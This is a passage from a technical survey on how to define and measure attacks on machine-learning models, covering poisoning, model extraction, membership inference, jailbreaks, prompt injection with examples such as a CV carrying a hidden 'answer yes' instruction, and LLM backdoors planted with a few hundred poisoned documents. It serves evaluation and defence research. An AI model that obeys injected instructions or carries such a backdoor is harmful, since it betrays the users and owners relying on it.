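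The paper's main subject is collusion, in which one attacker uses the results of another's attack. In one experiment, the attacker had to tell whether a group made up 45% or 55% of the people in a target model's training photographs. The attacker learned the difference from stand-in models. When these were trained independently of the target, the attacker was right 70% of the time on one set of face photographs and 55% on another. Copying the stand-ins from the target through queries raised accuracy to 98–99% and 91.5–93%.

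A threat model for a single attacker can therefore understate the danger. In the running example, four scores reveal the weights no matter who submits the queries. An attacker who can't query the model but buys those scores from a customer learns as much as one who can query it. The limit on queries should cover everyone who might share results.

### Attacks that break a condition

Some attacks fail Definition 1 however much access the attacker has.

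| Attack | Condition it fails | Property violated in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Benign consistency | Availability |
| Inputs that slow a model | Adversarial inconsistency | Availability |
| Membership inference | Adversarial inconsistency | Privacy |
| Model extraction | Adversarial inconsistency | Privacy |

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early example in which attackers send spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate email. A filter that trains on these messages starts to block legitimate email too. Owners can usually detect such attacks by monitoring accuracy, but they may already have trained or deployed the model by then.

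As with the bit flips that ruined whole classifiers, it is clearer to drop the benign consistency condition than to save Definition 1 by treating every input as a target. If every input were a target, no benign samples would be left to test, so the condition would not exclude anything.

A backdoor attack can also fall into this category by accident. When Duddu and colleagues put a backdoor in a CIFAR-100 classifier, its clean accuracy fell from 62.2% to 33.7% at the lowest poisoning rate they tested (5% in their table of results, 0.05% in their text). The attack had a trigger, but it reduced clean accuracy too much to meet any reasonable standard of benign consistency.

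Sponge examples, also known as energy-latency attacks, slow a model but need not cause any wrong prediction. Suppose a server normally takes 10 milliseconds per request, and an attacker's inputs take 300 milliseconds each. If one request in twenty comes from the attacker, the average rises to 24.5 milliseconds, and the server can handle only about 41 requests per second instead of 100. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks require only query access.

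In the earlier example, an attacker uses membership inference when querying a hospital's model to find out whether a patient's record was in its training data. According to Duddu and colleagues, an honest-but-curious client with a single query and a label can attempt this, so the attacker may act just as an ordinary customer would. There is little stealthiness to measure in that case, because nobody has altered an input or a weight.

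In model extraction, the attacker trains a copy on the model's outputs, so the attack works best when the model behaves normally. In one of Duddu and colleagues' tests, the target was 87.4% accurate on CIFAR-10. A copy made with 25,000 queries was 85.9% accurate and matched the target's predictions on 89.6% of test images. In the running example, the attacker can recover all the weights and the constant b from the four score queries, and the model labels all four inputs correctly. The attacker can therefore use the same queries to steal the model or to prepare an adversarial example.

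### Attacks on correctness or violations of security

One response to these exceptions is to keep the three conditions but limit what they define. The best argument for this is that the conditions are precise. An author can measure the distance between two photographs, the accuracy on benign samples and the share of inputs that receive the attacker's label, then set a threshold for each. The term "integrity violation" describes what is at stake, but it sets no thresholds and doesn't determine whether a particular altered photograph counts.

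Leaving the conditions unchanged also keeps their meaning precise. If "inconsistency" included slow answers and leaked records, a tester would no longer know what to measure. But the unchanged conditions can't define the whole field, as Wu and colleagues intended them to. They define only *selective* attacks on correctness, in which some answers have to stay right. This excludes indiscriminate poisoning, although it also attacks correctness.

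The other response is to define attacks by the security property they violate. The best argument for this is that owners want to prevent harm, whether or not it involves a wrong label. A hospital that tests its model only for mispredictions could leak patient records even if the model passes every test. This definition covers all four exceptions and distinguishes attackers who use the same method for different purposes.

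*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) offers another broad alternative, sorting attacks by whether they start from data or a model and whether they end at data or a model. Poisoning goes from data to model, membership inference from model to data, and extraction from model to model. This helps trace how one attack enables another, but the direction alone doesn't identify the harm done.

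Security properties have unclear boundaries too. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack on industrial control systems as availability poisoning, although it makes a detector miss real attacks, which looks more like an integrity violation. The list of properties also varies, as Duddu and colleagues include fairness and the NIST report adds misuse for generative models. A property still needs a measure, because a large but legitimate request can slow a server just as a malicious one does.

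It is better to define an attack by the security property it violates, and to use the three conditions to define one important class of integrity violations. An author can then keep the conditions that still apply and replace the rest. For an input that slows a model, the author can keep the conditions of stealthiness and a correct label, and replace the wrong prediction with a minimum increase in running time. For model extraction, the author can require a minimum level of agreement between the copy and the target on new inputs, within a maximum number of queries.

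A membership inference attack should be judged by the share of members it identifies at a stated false alarm rate. In one baseline test by Duddu and colleagues, the attack identified 1.5% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Random guessing with that false alarm rate would have identified 1% of members, so a reader needs the rate to see how little the attacker learned.

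## Stating the conditions for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than picking a label from a fixed list. Each token depends on the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and on the tokens written so far. Definition 1 relies on an original input, a distance and a correct label, which are often missing in this setting.

An attacker who alters a photograph of a stop sign starts from an existing image, but someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model can write the prompt from scratch. In that case there is no benign original x0, so the distance D_x(x0, xε) is undefined.

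Even when an original exists, researchers have no agreed way to measure how much a text has changed. Removing "not" from "Do not delete the files" reverses its meaning, while "Leave the files where they are" means almost the same as the original but shares only two words with it. Allowing only a few words to change therefore doesn't guarantee truth proximity, the assumption that the correct answer stays the same.

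Many tasks also have no single correct answer. Two good summaries of a report, for example, may have no sentence in common. C and I therefore can't be losses against one label, and somebody has to judge each answer.

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proposes a measure that does not require knowing the correct answers. It compares a model's probabilities for each possible next token before and after a small change to the prompt. Like prediction change for classifiers, this measure suits claims about stability. But it also counts changes in the answer's wording that leave the answer just as good, and an author still has to define a "small" change.

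The table shows what could serve as each condition for three kinds of attack.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Poisoned training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthiness, S | How rarely a filter flags the prompt | How rarely users or detectors notice the hidden instruction | How rarely inspectors find the poisoned documents |
| Benign consistency, C | The model refuses the plain request | The model does the user's task when the material is unaltered | The trained model behaves normally without the trigger |
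| Adversarial inconsistency, I | The model gives an answer that its policy forbids | The model carries out a task that the user didn't authorise | The model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger is present |

Stealthiness is the term most often missing from published definitions and tests of these attacks.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that obtains an answer the model should refuse. Wang and Luan define it as an input that gets past a model's safety mechanisms and makes the model disregard its policy. The only condition in this definition is adversarial inconsistency, measured against a policy instead of a correct label. Any response to a forbidden request is right if it refuses and wrong if it helps.

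The definition needs no stealthiness condition because the attacker is usually the user and doesn't have to deceive anyone. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, a jailbreak is an unconstrained input. If the provider filters prompts, an author can still define stealthiness as evading that filter when it is set to a stated false alarm rate.

Benign consistency remains useful as a precondition. If the model already answers the plain request, a harmful answer to a reworded one is an ordinary failure rather than a successful attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives copyright as an example. Some benchmarks count reproducing protected text as a security failure, although some models have no explicit restriction against it and may do it without any attack. Testers can avoid this problem by first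 removing the plain requests that a model doesn't refuse.

C_A, the accuracy of the altered model on benign inputs, becomes relevant when attackers retrain a model to obtain forbidden answers. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attackers needn't preserve the model's general abilities. Dropping the requirement to preserve C_A makes it trivial to attack an image classifier, but it doesn't make a jailbreak trivial, because a ruined model can't supply the forbidden information.

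The inconsistency condition also has a trivial case. Rando and colleagues mention a user who asks a model to repeat harmful text the user supplied. The output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing. A definition can exclude this case by requiring the output to contain harmful information that was not in the prompt.

### Two judges and one set of answers

Suppose researchers try 100 jailbreak prompts on each of two models. One judge counts every answer that complies with the request, while a second judge counts only answers that would help someone cause harm. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

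| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 40 | 60 |
| Complies, but the answer is wrong or useless | 45 | 10 |
| Complies with a usable answer | 15 | 30 |
| Success rate, compliance judge | 60% | 40% |
| Success rate, usefulness judge | 15% | 30% |

Model 1 looks more vulnerable by the compliance judge's scores and Model 2 by the usefulness judge's, although both judges scored the same answers without error. The compliance judge is suitable for testing whether a model's refusals hold, and the usefulness judge for estimating how much harm could result. An attack success rate is therefore incomplete without the judge's instructions.

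Published results show similar reversals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a judge that applied fixed rules. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Judges can also misapply a standard that everyone accepts. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. A classifier built for the purpose had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

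Suppose, for illustration, that people considered 300 of the 596 answers harmful, a true success rate of 50%. The classifier would flag about 350 answers, giving a measured success rate of 59%. The chat model with the lowest recall would correctly flag 18 of the 300 harmful answers. Including false alarms, it would flag about 20, giving a measured rate between 3% and 4%.

Errors may be more common on the unusual answers that attacks produce. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a follow-up study by Schwinn and others, people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful, even if the instructions in the answer wouldn't work. By this standard, only 1,437 answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way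 round.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on these answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This probably understates how well they do on ordinary output, because one automated judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the sample, and the sample left out the easy refusals that make up most of a model's responses to attacks.

False alarms matter most when an attack counts as successful if any one of many answers looks harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers (an illustrative figure), it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent, harmless answers to a request. One attack in the study used up to 10,000 attempts per request.

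*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful answers that the judge missed. In the example with 596 answers, the classifier's count of 350 would become about 292, close to the true 300, but the weakest chat model's count of 20 would become 18. Dividing by recall as well would account for the missed answers, but the researchers couldn't estimate recall for all answers because people labelled only those that the first judge had flagged.

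### A formal definition of prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. For example, a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has enough experience, and the applicant has added an instruction to the CV to answer "yes". *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines such an attack as a change to the data for a target task that makes the application accomplish an injected task, chosen by the attacker, instead. In the example, the target task is to answer the manager's question, and the injected task is to answer "yes".

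The three conditions fit this definition better than they fit a jailbreak. There is an original, x0, the CV without the added instruction. The attacker can't change the manager's question or the model's weights, so benign consistency is a property of the application before the attack. Liu and colleagues measure it as performance on the target task without an attack. GPT-4's performance ranged from 0.38 for summaries to 0.96 for classifying text as positive or negative. The tasks use different metrics, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

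Liu and colleagues measure success in two ways. The attack success value compares the application's response with the correct answer to the injected task. The matching rate compares it with the model's response when given the injected task directly. The difference matters when the model is bad at the injected task. When that task was to write a summary, GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction about as well as it could. Its attack success value was only 0.38 to 0.42, but it scored 0.41 on the same task without an attack, and the matching rate was 0.76 to 0.83.

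If both tasks have the same correct answer, no one can tell whether the attack succeeded. A spam filter that answers "not spam" may be following the attacker or judging a harmless message correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore chose examples with different correct answers when both tasks were of the same type. This is the same safeguard as requiring the attacker's label yε to differ from the correct one.

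Their definition has no stealthiness condition, and an attacker may add any text at all. An author who wants one could use the results for detectors:

| Detector | Altered data missed | Unaltered data flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Measures how unusual the text is | 77–100% | 0–3% |
| Asks GPT-4 whether to accept the data | 0% | 15–93% |
| Checks whether GPT-4 still follows a test instruction | 0–12% | 0–7% |

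The ranges cover seven target tasks. The same attack, which combined several methods, was stealthy against the first detector but not the third. The second detector caught all of the altered data, but for some tasks it also rejected most of the unaltered data.

The word "instead" in the definition causes a different problem. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email as requested but also forwards a private file because a message told it to. Under a literal reading, this is not a prompt injection because the assistant accomplished the target task, even though the attacker got the file. A better condition is that the model carries out an instruction the user didn't authorise, whether or not it also does the user's task.

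Whether an instruction is authorised depends on more than its text. "Send the invoice to accounts" in a message is an attack if the user asked only for a summary, but not if the user told the assistant to do whatever the message requested. The taxonomy in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) therefore classifies an injected instruction together with the user's authorised task and the system in which the model runs.

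### Poisoned training text

An attacker can poison a language model by adding documents to its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight set-ups three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

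The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. If every token in a text had a probability of 1 in 50, its perplexity would be 50. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

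The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded for every model size with 250 or 500, and in those cases the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker's budget for this backdoor is therefore better stated as a number of documents than as a percentage.

The increase in perplexity combines adversarial inconsistency with part of benign consistency. A model that always wrote gibberish would show no increase, so a large increase means that text without the trigger was far more predictable. But the measure can't detect a moderate loss of quality in text without the trigger. For example, if one model's perplexity rises from 10 to 260 and another's rises from 30 to 280, both increase by 250, although the second model writes less predictable text without the trigger.

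A second set of experiments separated the conditions. Souly and colleagues continued the training of Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured three rates:

| Measure | Input | Desired result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | No trigger | The model stays in English |
| Near-trigger accuracy | A phrase that resembles the trigger | The model stays in English |
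| Attack success rate | The trigger | The model switches to German |

Near-trigger accuracy is a model's accuracy on the benign samples most likely to activate a badly learned backdoor by mistake. In one experiment, it fell somewhat after poisoning, while clean accuracy didn't change.

"Clean accuracy" here measures only the language of the text, so a model could score 100% while writing nonsense in English. Souly and colleagues therefore also gave one poisoned model eight standard tests of reading, reasoning and knowledge. Its scores differed from the clean model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence of benign consistency, but the model had received 995 steps of clean training after only five poisoned ones, which may have repaired some damage. Near-trigger accuracy also recovered during clean training.

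The researchers chose a change of language partly because harmful answers are not errors at this stage. A model without safety training is expected to continue harmful text with more harmful text. The reference for adversarial inconsistency therefore depends on when the model is tested. In a third set of experiments, the researchers took a model that already refused harmful requests, removed the questions it didn't refuse, and trained it to comply when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

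Souly and colleagues assume that the attacker wants the backdoor to stay "covert", meaning that the model behaves normally without the trigger (benign consistency). They didn't measure whether anyone would find the poisoned documents, but the documents' rarity would help the attacker. If all training documents were as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest model's data would contain about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A program that searched for gibberish might do much better, but it would also flag the harmless oddities common in real data.

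The results apply to simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion weights. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the later training that turns a model into an assistant removed the pretraining backdoors. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack on a finished assistant.

### Older and newer problems compared

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older attacks on classifiers. Their position paper, first posted in 2025 and published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares the two kinds of attack in seven respects.

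| | Classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Defining success | A wrong label | An answer that somebody considers harmful |
| Limiting the attack | A small distance from the original | Almost any prompt, and sometimes changes to the weights |
| Delimiting the data | Separate, known training and test examples | Vast, often undisclosed collections with many duplicates |
| Searching for attacks | Automated methods reliably find strong attacks | People still find stronger attacks than programs do |
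| Building defences | Some come with proofs for a stated budget | Mostly ad hoc, without guarantees |
| Measuring results | Accuracy on a fixed test set | Harm and usefulness, often judged by another model |
| Reproducing results | Known models and data | Closed models that providers may change without notice |

Without a formal definition of harm, a program searching for attacks has no exact quantity to optimise. This makes strong attacks harder to find, and without them nobody can tell whether a defence works. Automated judges can also bias the results. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score. Usefulness is also hard to measure, but testers can't leave it out, because a model can be safe simply by refusing every request, which makes it useless.

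Rando and colleagues check six research areas for the seven difficulties. They find all seven in poisoning and only three in membership inference. In jailbreaks and prompt injection, they find all except delimiting the data. These are judgements rather than measurements, and one seems too harsh. They list defining success as a difficulty for prompt injection, but they also write that the goal is often clear. For example, testers can check directly whether an agent sent an unauthorised email.

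The comparison also makes the older problems look better defined than they were. Wrong labels are easy to count, so results could be compared, but researchers disagreed about which label to use as the reference. Rando and colleagues themselves call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient for security, and note that it remains largely unsolved.

They also discuss opposing views. One is that jailbreaks are a simpler problem, because a model should never give certain information, whatever the context. They reply that the same information can take many forms, so "never" is hard to define and test. Another is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but argue that most models still give harmful answers under the strongest attacks. Their claim of "not making any progress" is therefore about worst-case security, and ordinary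 users may still be safer than before.

### Simpler objectives and the objections to them

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis at about the same time. They argue that researchers should split the problem into measurable parts. A benchmark could cover one narrow kind of harm, such as the use of slurs, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. Separate benchmarks for copyright, fairness and toxicity would also stop a single score from mixing a model's robustness with its developer's choice of policy.

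Schwinn and colleagues' most precise suggestion removes the need for a judge. Developers would train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a certain hidden input. An attack succeeds if the model reveals the key, which anyone can check by comparing two strings. Because the researchers know that a successful input exists, a failed attack means that the search was too weak, whereas a failed attack in ordinary jailbreaking may also mean that the model is robust. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend open models, fixed versions and shared leaderboards, so that others can repeat the tests.

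The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that success on simple tasks may not carry over to real systems. Defences that withstood small changes to images sometimes failed against simple changes of colour. People working by hand also found that merely rewording a request could get past most leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks hadn't revealed. A second objection is that models improve so quickly, solutions to small problems may soon be obsolete. Rando and colleagues discuss the related view that researchers avoid artificial limits on prompts because they are finally studying real security problems.

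Later work supports both sides. The judges' errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety* strengthen the case for objectives that don't need a judge. That paper also offers a set of requests on which judges are more reliable, but choosing requests this way could leave out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda. On the other side, *The Devil is in the Context* found gaps in nine widely used prompt injection benchmarks, and new test cases aimed at such gaps revealed successful attacks that the original cases had missed. Broader tests take more work, however. *PIArena* (2026) notes that agent benchmarks are often complicated to set up, and that most prompt injection benchmarks lack the framework needed to evaluate defences thoroughly.

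Simple objectives are better for comparing two search methods, because a difference between the methods' success rates can't come from the judge. But these objectives are a poor basis for claims about deployed assistants. A model may protect its key against every known attack and still give harmful answers, because recognising a harmful request is a different task from checking for a hidden input.

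## Checking whether a reported attack meets its conditions

The checks below are for classifiers. They follow the order an author would write the definition in, starting with errors, then normal behaviour, then what someone might notice. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

Anyone checking a reported attack first needs the reference label, because every later count depends on it. If nobody has relabelled any of the altered images, the reported successes rest on the assumption that the changes preserved the correct labels.

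### Which samples can count as successes

Suppose a model labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attacker alters all 1,000, and the model then labels only 470 correctly. The total error rate is now 53%, but the model had mislabelled 60 of the images before the attack. If it still mislabels all 60, the attack caused the other 470 errors, so its success rate is 50% on the 940 images that the model originally labelled correctly.

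The two accuracies don't determine this rate. If the changes corrected 20 of the 60 original mistakes, 450 of the 940 eligible images would still be classified correctly. The attack would have caused 490 errors, a success rate of 52%. A checker therefore needs the results for each image as well as the totals.

Many papers don't restrict the count to eligible samples. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives a common formula, which divides the number of samples misclassified within the perturbation budget by the total number of samples. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models attack defended image classifiers, reports an accuracy of 85.8% when the images are returned unaltered. The common formula would therefore give an attack that changes nothing a success rate of about 14%.

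*JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a model that makes decisions, leaves out questions that the model already gets wrong. It also sends each original and each altered question three times, because the same request doesn't always return the same answer. An attack succeeds only if at least two answers to the original are right and at least two answers to the altered question are wrong. Of 2,388 answers to original questions, only 4 (0.17%) were wrong, so chance explains very few of the successes.

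However, an altered question in this benchmark counts only if it passes a review, so the denominator of the success rate depends on the attack. Suppose two methods each alter 900 questions. With method A, 300 pass the review and 150 of those succeed, a rate of 50%, while with method B, 800 pass and 320 succeed, a rate of 40%. Method A has the higher success rate, but method B produces more than twice as many valid successes. Leaving out inputs on which the attack program crashes distorts the rate in the same way, and Cinà and colleagues found that some published attack programs crash. Authors should therefore report how many samples the attacker started with and how many remained after each step.

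### What a backdoor adds

For a backdoor attack with a target label, the success rate must also exclude images that already belong to the target class. Suppose an evaluator adds the trigger to 1,000 test images and the model gives the target label to 190 of them, a raw rate of 19%. If 100 of the images belong to the target class and 95 of these are among the 190, half of the apparent successes are correct answers. The success rate on images from other classes is 95 out of 900, or 10.6%. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) calculates the rate this way.

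Some of the remaining 95 images might have received the target label without a backdoor. The evaluator can check this by running the same 900 images through both models, with and without the trigger. The table shows how many images receive the target label in each case.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Benign model | 5 | 18 |
| Backdoored model | 9 | 95 |

The benign model gives the target label to 18 triggered images, so a rate of 2% can occur without a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues observed such a natural rate in their reference models. The rate can be much higher. The optimised trigger in Roy and colleagues' weight attack made an unaltered model give the target label about half the time or more. If the backdoored model gave the target label to 90 untriggered images instead of 9, it would simply be mislabelling images, as Dahme's model did with trucks.

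*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts successes only among samples that the backdoored model labels correctly without the trigger. This excludes errors that don't depend on the trigger, but not errors that the trigger would also cause in a benign model, so a complete report also needs to test a benign model on samples with the trigger.

Another formula subtracts the baseline but uses the wrong denominator. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) does not count an image as a success if it belongs to the target class or if a comparison model already gives it the target label, but it still divides by the whole test set. If all 18 images in the example are among the 95, this gives 77 of 1,000, or 7.7%. A perfect backdoor could score at most 88.2%, because 118 of the images in the denominator can never count as successes. The same test can produce a success rate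 of 19%, 10.6% or 7.7%, depending on the formula.

Jailbreaks also need a baseline, which is the success rate of unmodified prompts. In results cited by *Comparison requires valid measurement*, judges counted 31% to 52% of answers to unmodified prompts as successes, depending on the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore reports this baseline alongside each attack's success rate, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends giving unmodified prompts as many attempts as the attack gets.

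### Whether a loss of accuracy is real

Suppose the benign model labels 940 of 1,000 benign images correctly and the backdoored model labels 935 correctly, an accuracy loss of 0.5 percentage points. If the two results came from independent tests, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance, would be about 1.1 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance.

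But the tests aren't independent, because both models labelled the same images. An image that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to show which model is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a paired test, based on one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It considers only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each such image is as likely to favour one model as the other.

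The table shows three ways the same loss of five correct answers could arise. The last column gives the probability of at least that many newly wrong answers if the models are equally accurate.

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Loss in points | Paired standard error | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 15 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 21% |
| 45 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 33% |

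In the first row, all five changes are for the worse, which is some evidence of a real loss. In the last row, 85 answers changed, and having five more changes for the worse than for the better is not unusual. The accuracies are 94% and 93.5% in every row, so readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only accuracy.

Kübler and colleagues developed their test to find out whether faster versions of language models are less accurate. In one case, running a model at lower numerical precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 points on 25,282 questions. The loss was clearly significant, with a paired standard error of 0.19 points. Treating the two results as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.44 points.

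They also reran the original model without changing anything, and 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. With different software or hardware, up to 2.8% did. An owner who compares a language model's answers with an old log should therefore expect some changes even if nobody has tampered with the model.

A loss that isn't statistically significant may still be too large for benign consistency. If every non-significant loss were allowed, an attack could pass by being tested on so few images that no loss would be significant. Suppose the definition allows a loss of at most one point. A rough upper limit on the true loss is the measured loss plus two standard errors. In the first row of the table, this limit is about 0.9 points, so the attack probably meets the definition even though the loss is statistically significant. In the last row, it is about 2.3 points, so the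 test hasn't shown that the attack meets the definition.

If all five newly wrong images in the first row belong to one class of 100, that class loses five points. But an evaluator who searches many classes for the largest loss will often find a large one by chance. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on five images in each of ten classes. The probability that the backdoored model is wrong on all five is 3% for a given class, but 27% for at least one of the ten. Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test accounts for this by simulating random changes in every group many times and comparing the largest simulated losses with the largest observed one. They apply it to different benchmarks, but an evaluator could also use it for classes.

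The paired test compares two particular models. If an attacker trains a backdoored model from scratch, some of its changed answers may come from the randomness of training rather than the poison. Repeating the training shows how much accuracy varies between runs. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* reports averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

### Who or what looked for the change

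A claim that an attack is stealthy is incomplete unless it specifies who the observer is and what they could compare the altered input with. For example, Liu and colleagues found that people notice more altered images when they can see the originals.

Automated detectors also differ in what they examine. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* describes some that receive the training data, some that receive the finished model and sometimes a few clean samples, and some that receive an input submitted to the model. A scan of the training data may still find an attack that evades a filter on submitted inputs.

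The checker should also ask whether the detector's developers knew about the attack. If the attack was designed to evade an older detector, that detector's failure shows little about others. A stricter test uses a detector built with full knowledge of how the attack works. Choudhary and colleagues didn't build one, arguing that their theorem covers tailored detectors. But the theorem guarantees nothing for the models they tested, so testing a tailored detector would still have been useful.

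Wider tests have overturned some earlier claims. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 backdoor attacks against 17 defences. Many of these attacks are designed to hide the trigger, or its traces in the features that a model computes. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed, meaning its success rate was below 60%, against at least one defence that removes or retrains parts of the model. Some attacks with nearly invisible triggers lost almost all their success under such defences, while some with obvious triggers kept a third or more.

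An owner can remove a backdoor without detecting it, for example by repairing every downloaded model as a precaution. The attack's success rate after repair therefore measures how well the attack survives, and an author should report it separately from detection rates.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured stealthiness without relying on particular defences. They compared ten attacks on four image datasets by their "footprints", the measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour in the inputs, features and parameters. They tested 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate on one type of network, and some attacks on two other types.

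No attack had the smallest footprint in the inputs, features and parameters all at once. Even the most balanced attack was near the 42nd percentile in the place where it ranked worst (lower percentiles mean smaller footprints). Attacks that changed inputs less tended to have slightly larger footprints in the parameters, with an average rank correlation of −0.28. The correlation was −0.09 between inputs and features, and 0.42 between features and parameters. A small footprint in one place is therefore poor evidence of a small footprint in another.

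The two studies share authors, so they aren't independent. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are incomplete and that an attacker could optimise against them. Their results still give good reason to reject an unqualified claim that a backdoor is "stealthy" if its author examined only the images.

### When a re-test gives the wrong verdict

An attack can fail in a re-test because of the software rather than the method. Cinà and colleagues scored 102 attacks by how close they came to the smallest successful changes to the input that any of them had found. On CIFAR-10, one version of a well-known attack scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored 26%. Anyone who used only the weaker version could wrongly conclude that the attack was poor or the model robust.

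A badly installed detector causes the opposite mistake, because it misses attacks that a working one would catch. A checker should therefore first try the detector on an attack that it is known to catch. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar precaution in a system for testing combinations of defences, which first runs each defence alone and compares the result with the published one. Without this baseline, a tester can't tell whether a poor result comes from the combination or from a defence that was already unstable. The researchers surveyed 35 defences and brought 11 into the system. The other 24 didn't necessarily fail to reproduce their published results, because the defences also had to work with other tools.

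### Testing all the conditions together

An attack may meet each condition in a different experiment without ever meeting all three at once. Suppose an author tests three perturbation budgets.

| Largest change, in steps | Success rate | Share that viewers flag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | 50% | 30% |
| 16 | 90% | 75% |

The claims "success of up to 90%" and "flagged as rarely as 10% of the time" are both accurate, but no single version of the attack achieves both rates.

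Separate results can also mislead when they come from the same budget. With a budget of 8 steps, half the images fool the model and the changes to 70% go unnoticed. The share that meet both conditions could be from 20% to 50%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If the changes that fool the model are also the easiest to see, the share will be near the lower end. Finding the actual share requires checking each image for both conditions.

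Tajalli and colleagues' results show why stealthiness and success should be assessed together. On one dataset, the combination with the smallest shift in features and the smallest parameter response to the trigger succeeded only about 1% of the time. It left few traces because the backdoor had hardly formed. With more poisoned data, the same attack succeeded 73.6% of the time, and the parameter response was about 150 times as large. Excluding combinations with success rates below 60% or 80% did not change the study's main conclusion, but such failures can make an individual attack look stealthier than it is.

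Some attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at inference. In one case on CIFAR-10, the largest change to a colour value was about 16 steps in the training images and 48 in the images meant to activate the backdoor. A claim about stealthiness at inference has to be based on the stronger trigger, because that trigger produces the reported success rate.

### A short form for reporting an attack

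Tajalli and colleagues recommend stating the threat model, poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate, then the footprints in the inputs, features and parameters. The form below adapts their list to Wu and colleagues' three conditions. The author should choose the thresholds for each condition before running the test. The entries are illustrative and continue the backdoor example.

| Item | What to state | Example |
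|---|---|---|
| Reference label | Who decides the correct label, and for which version of the input | The majority of five people who see the image with the trigger |
| Benign set | Its source and size, and which samples are not eligible | 1,000 test images that the attacker never used; 100 belong to the target class |
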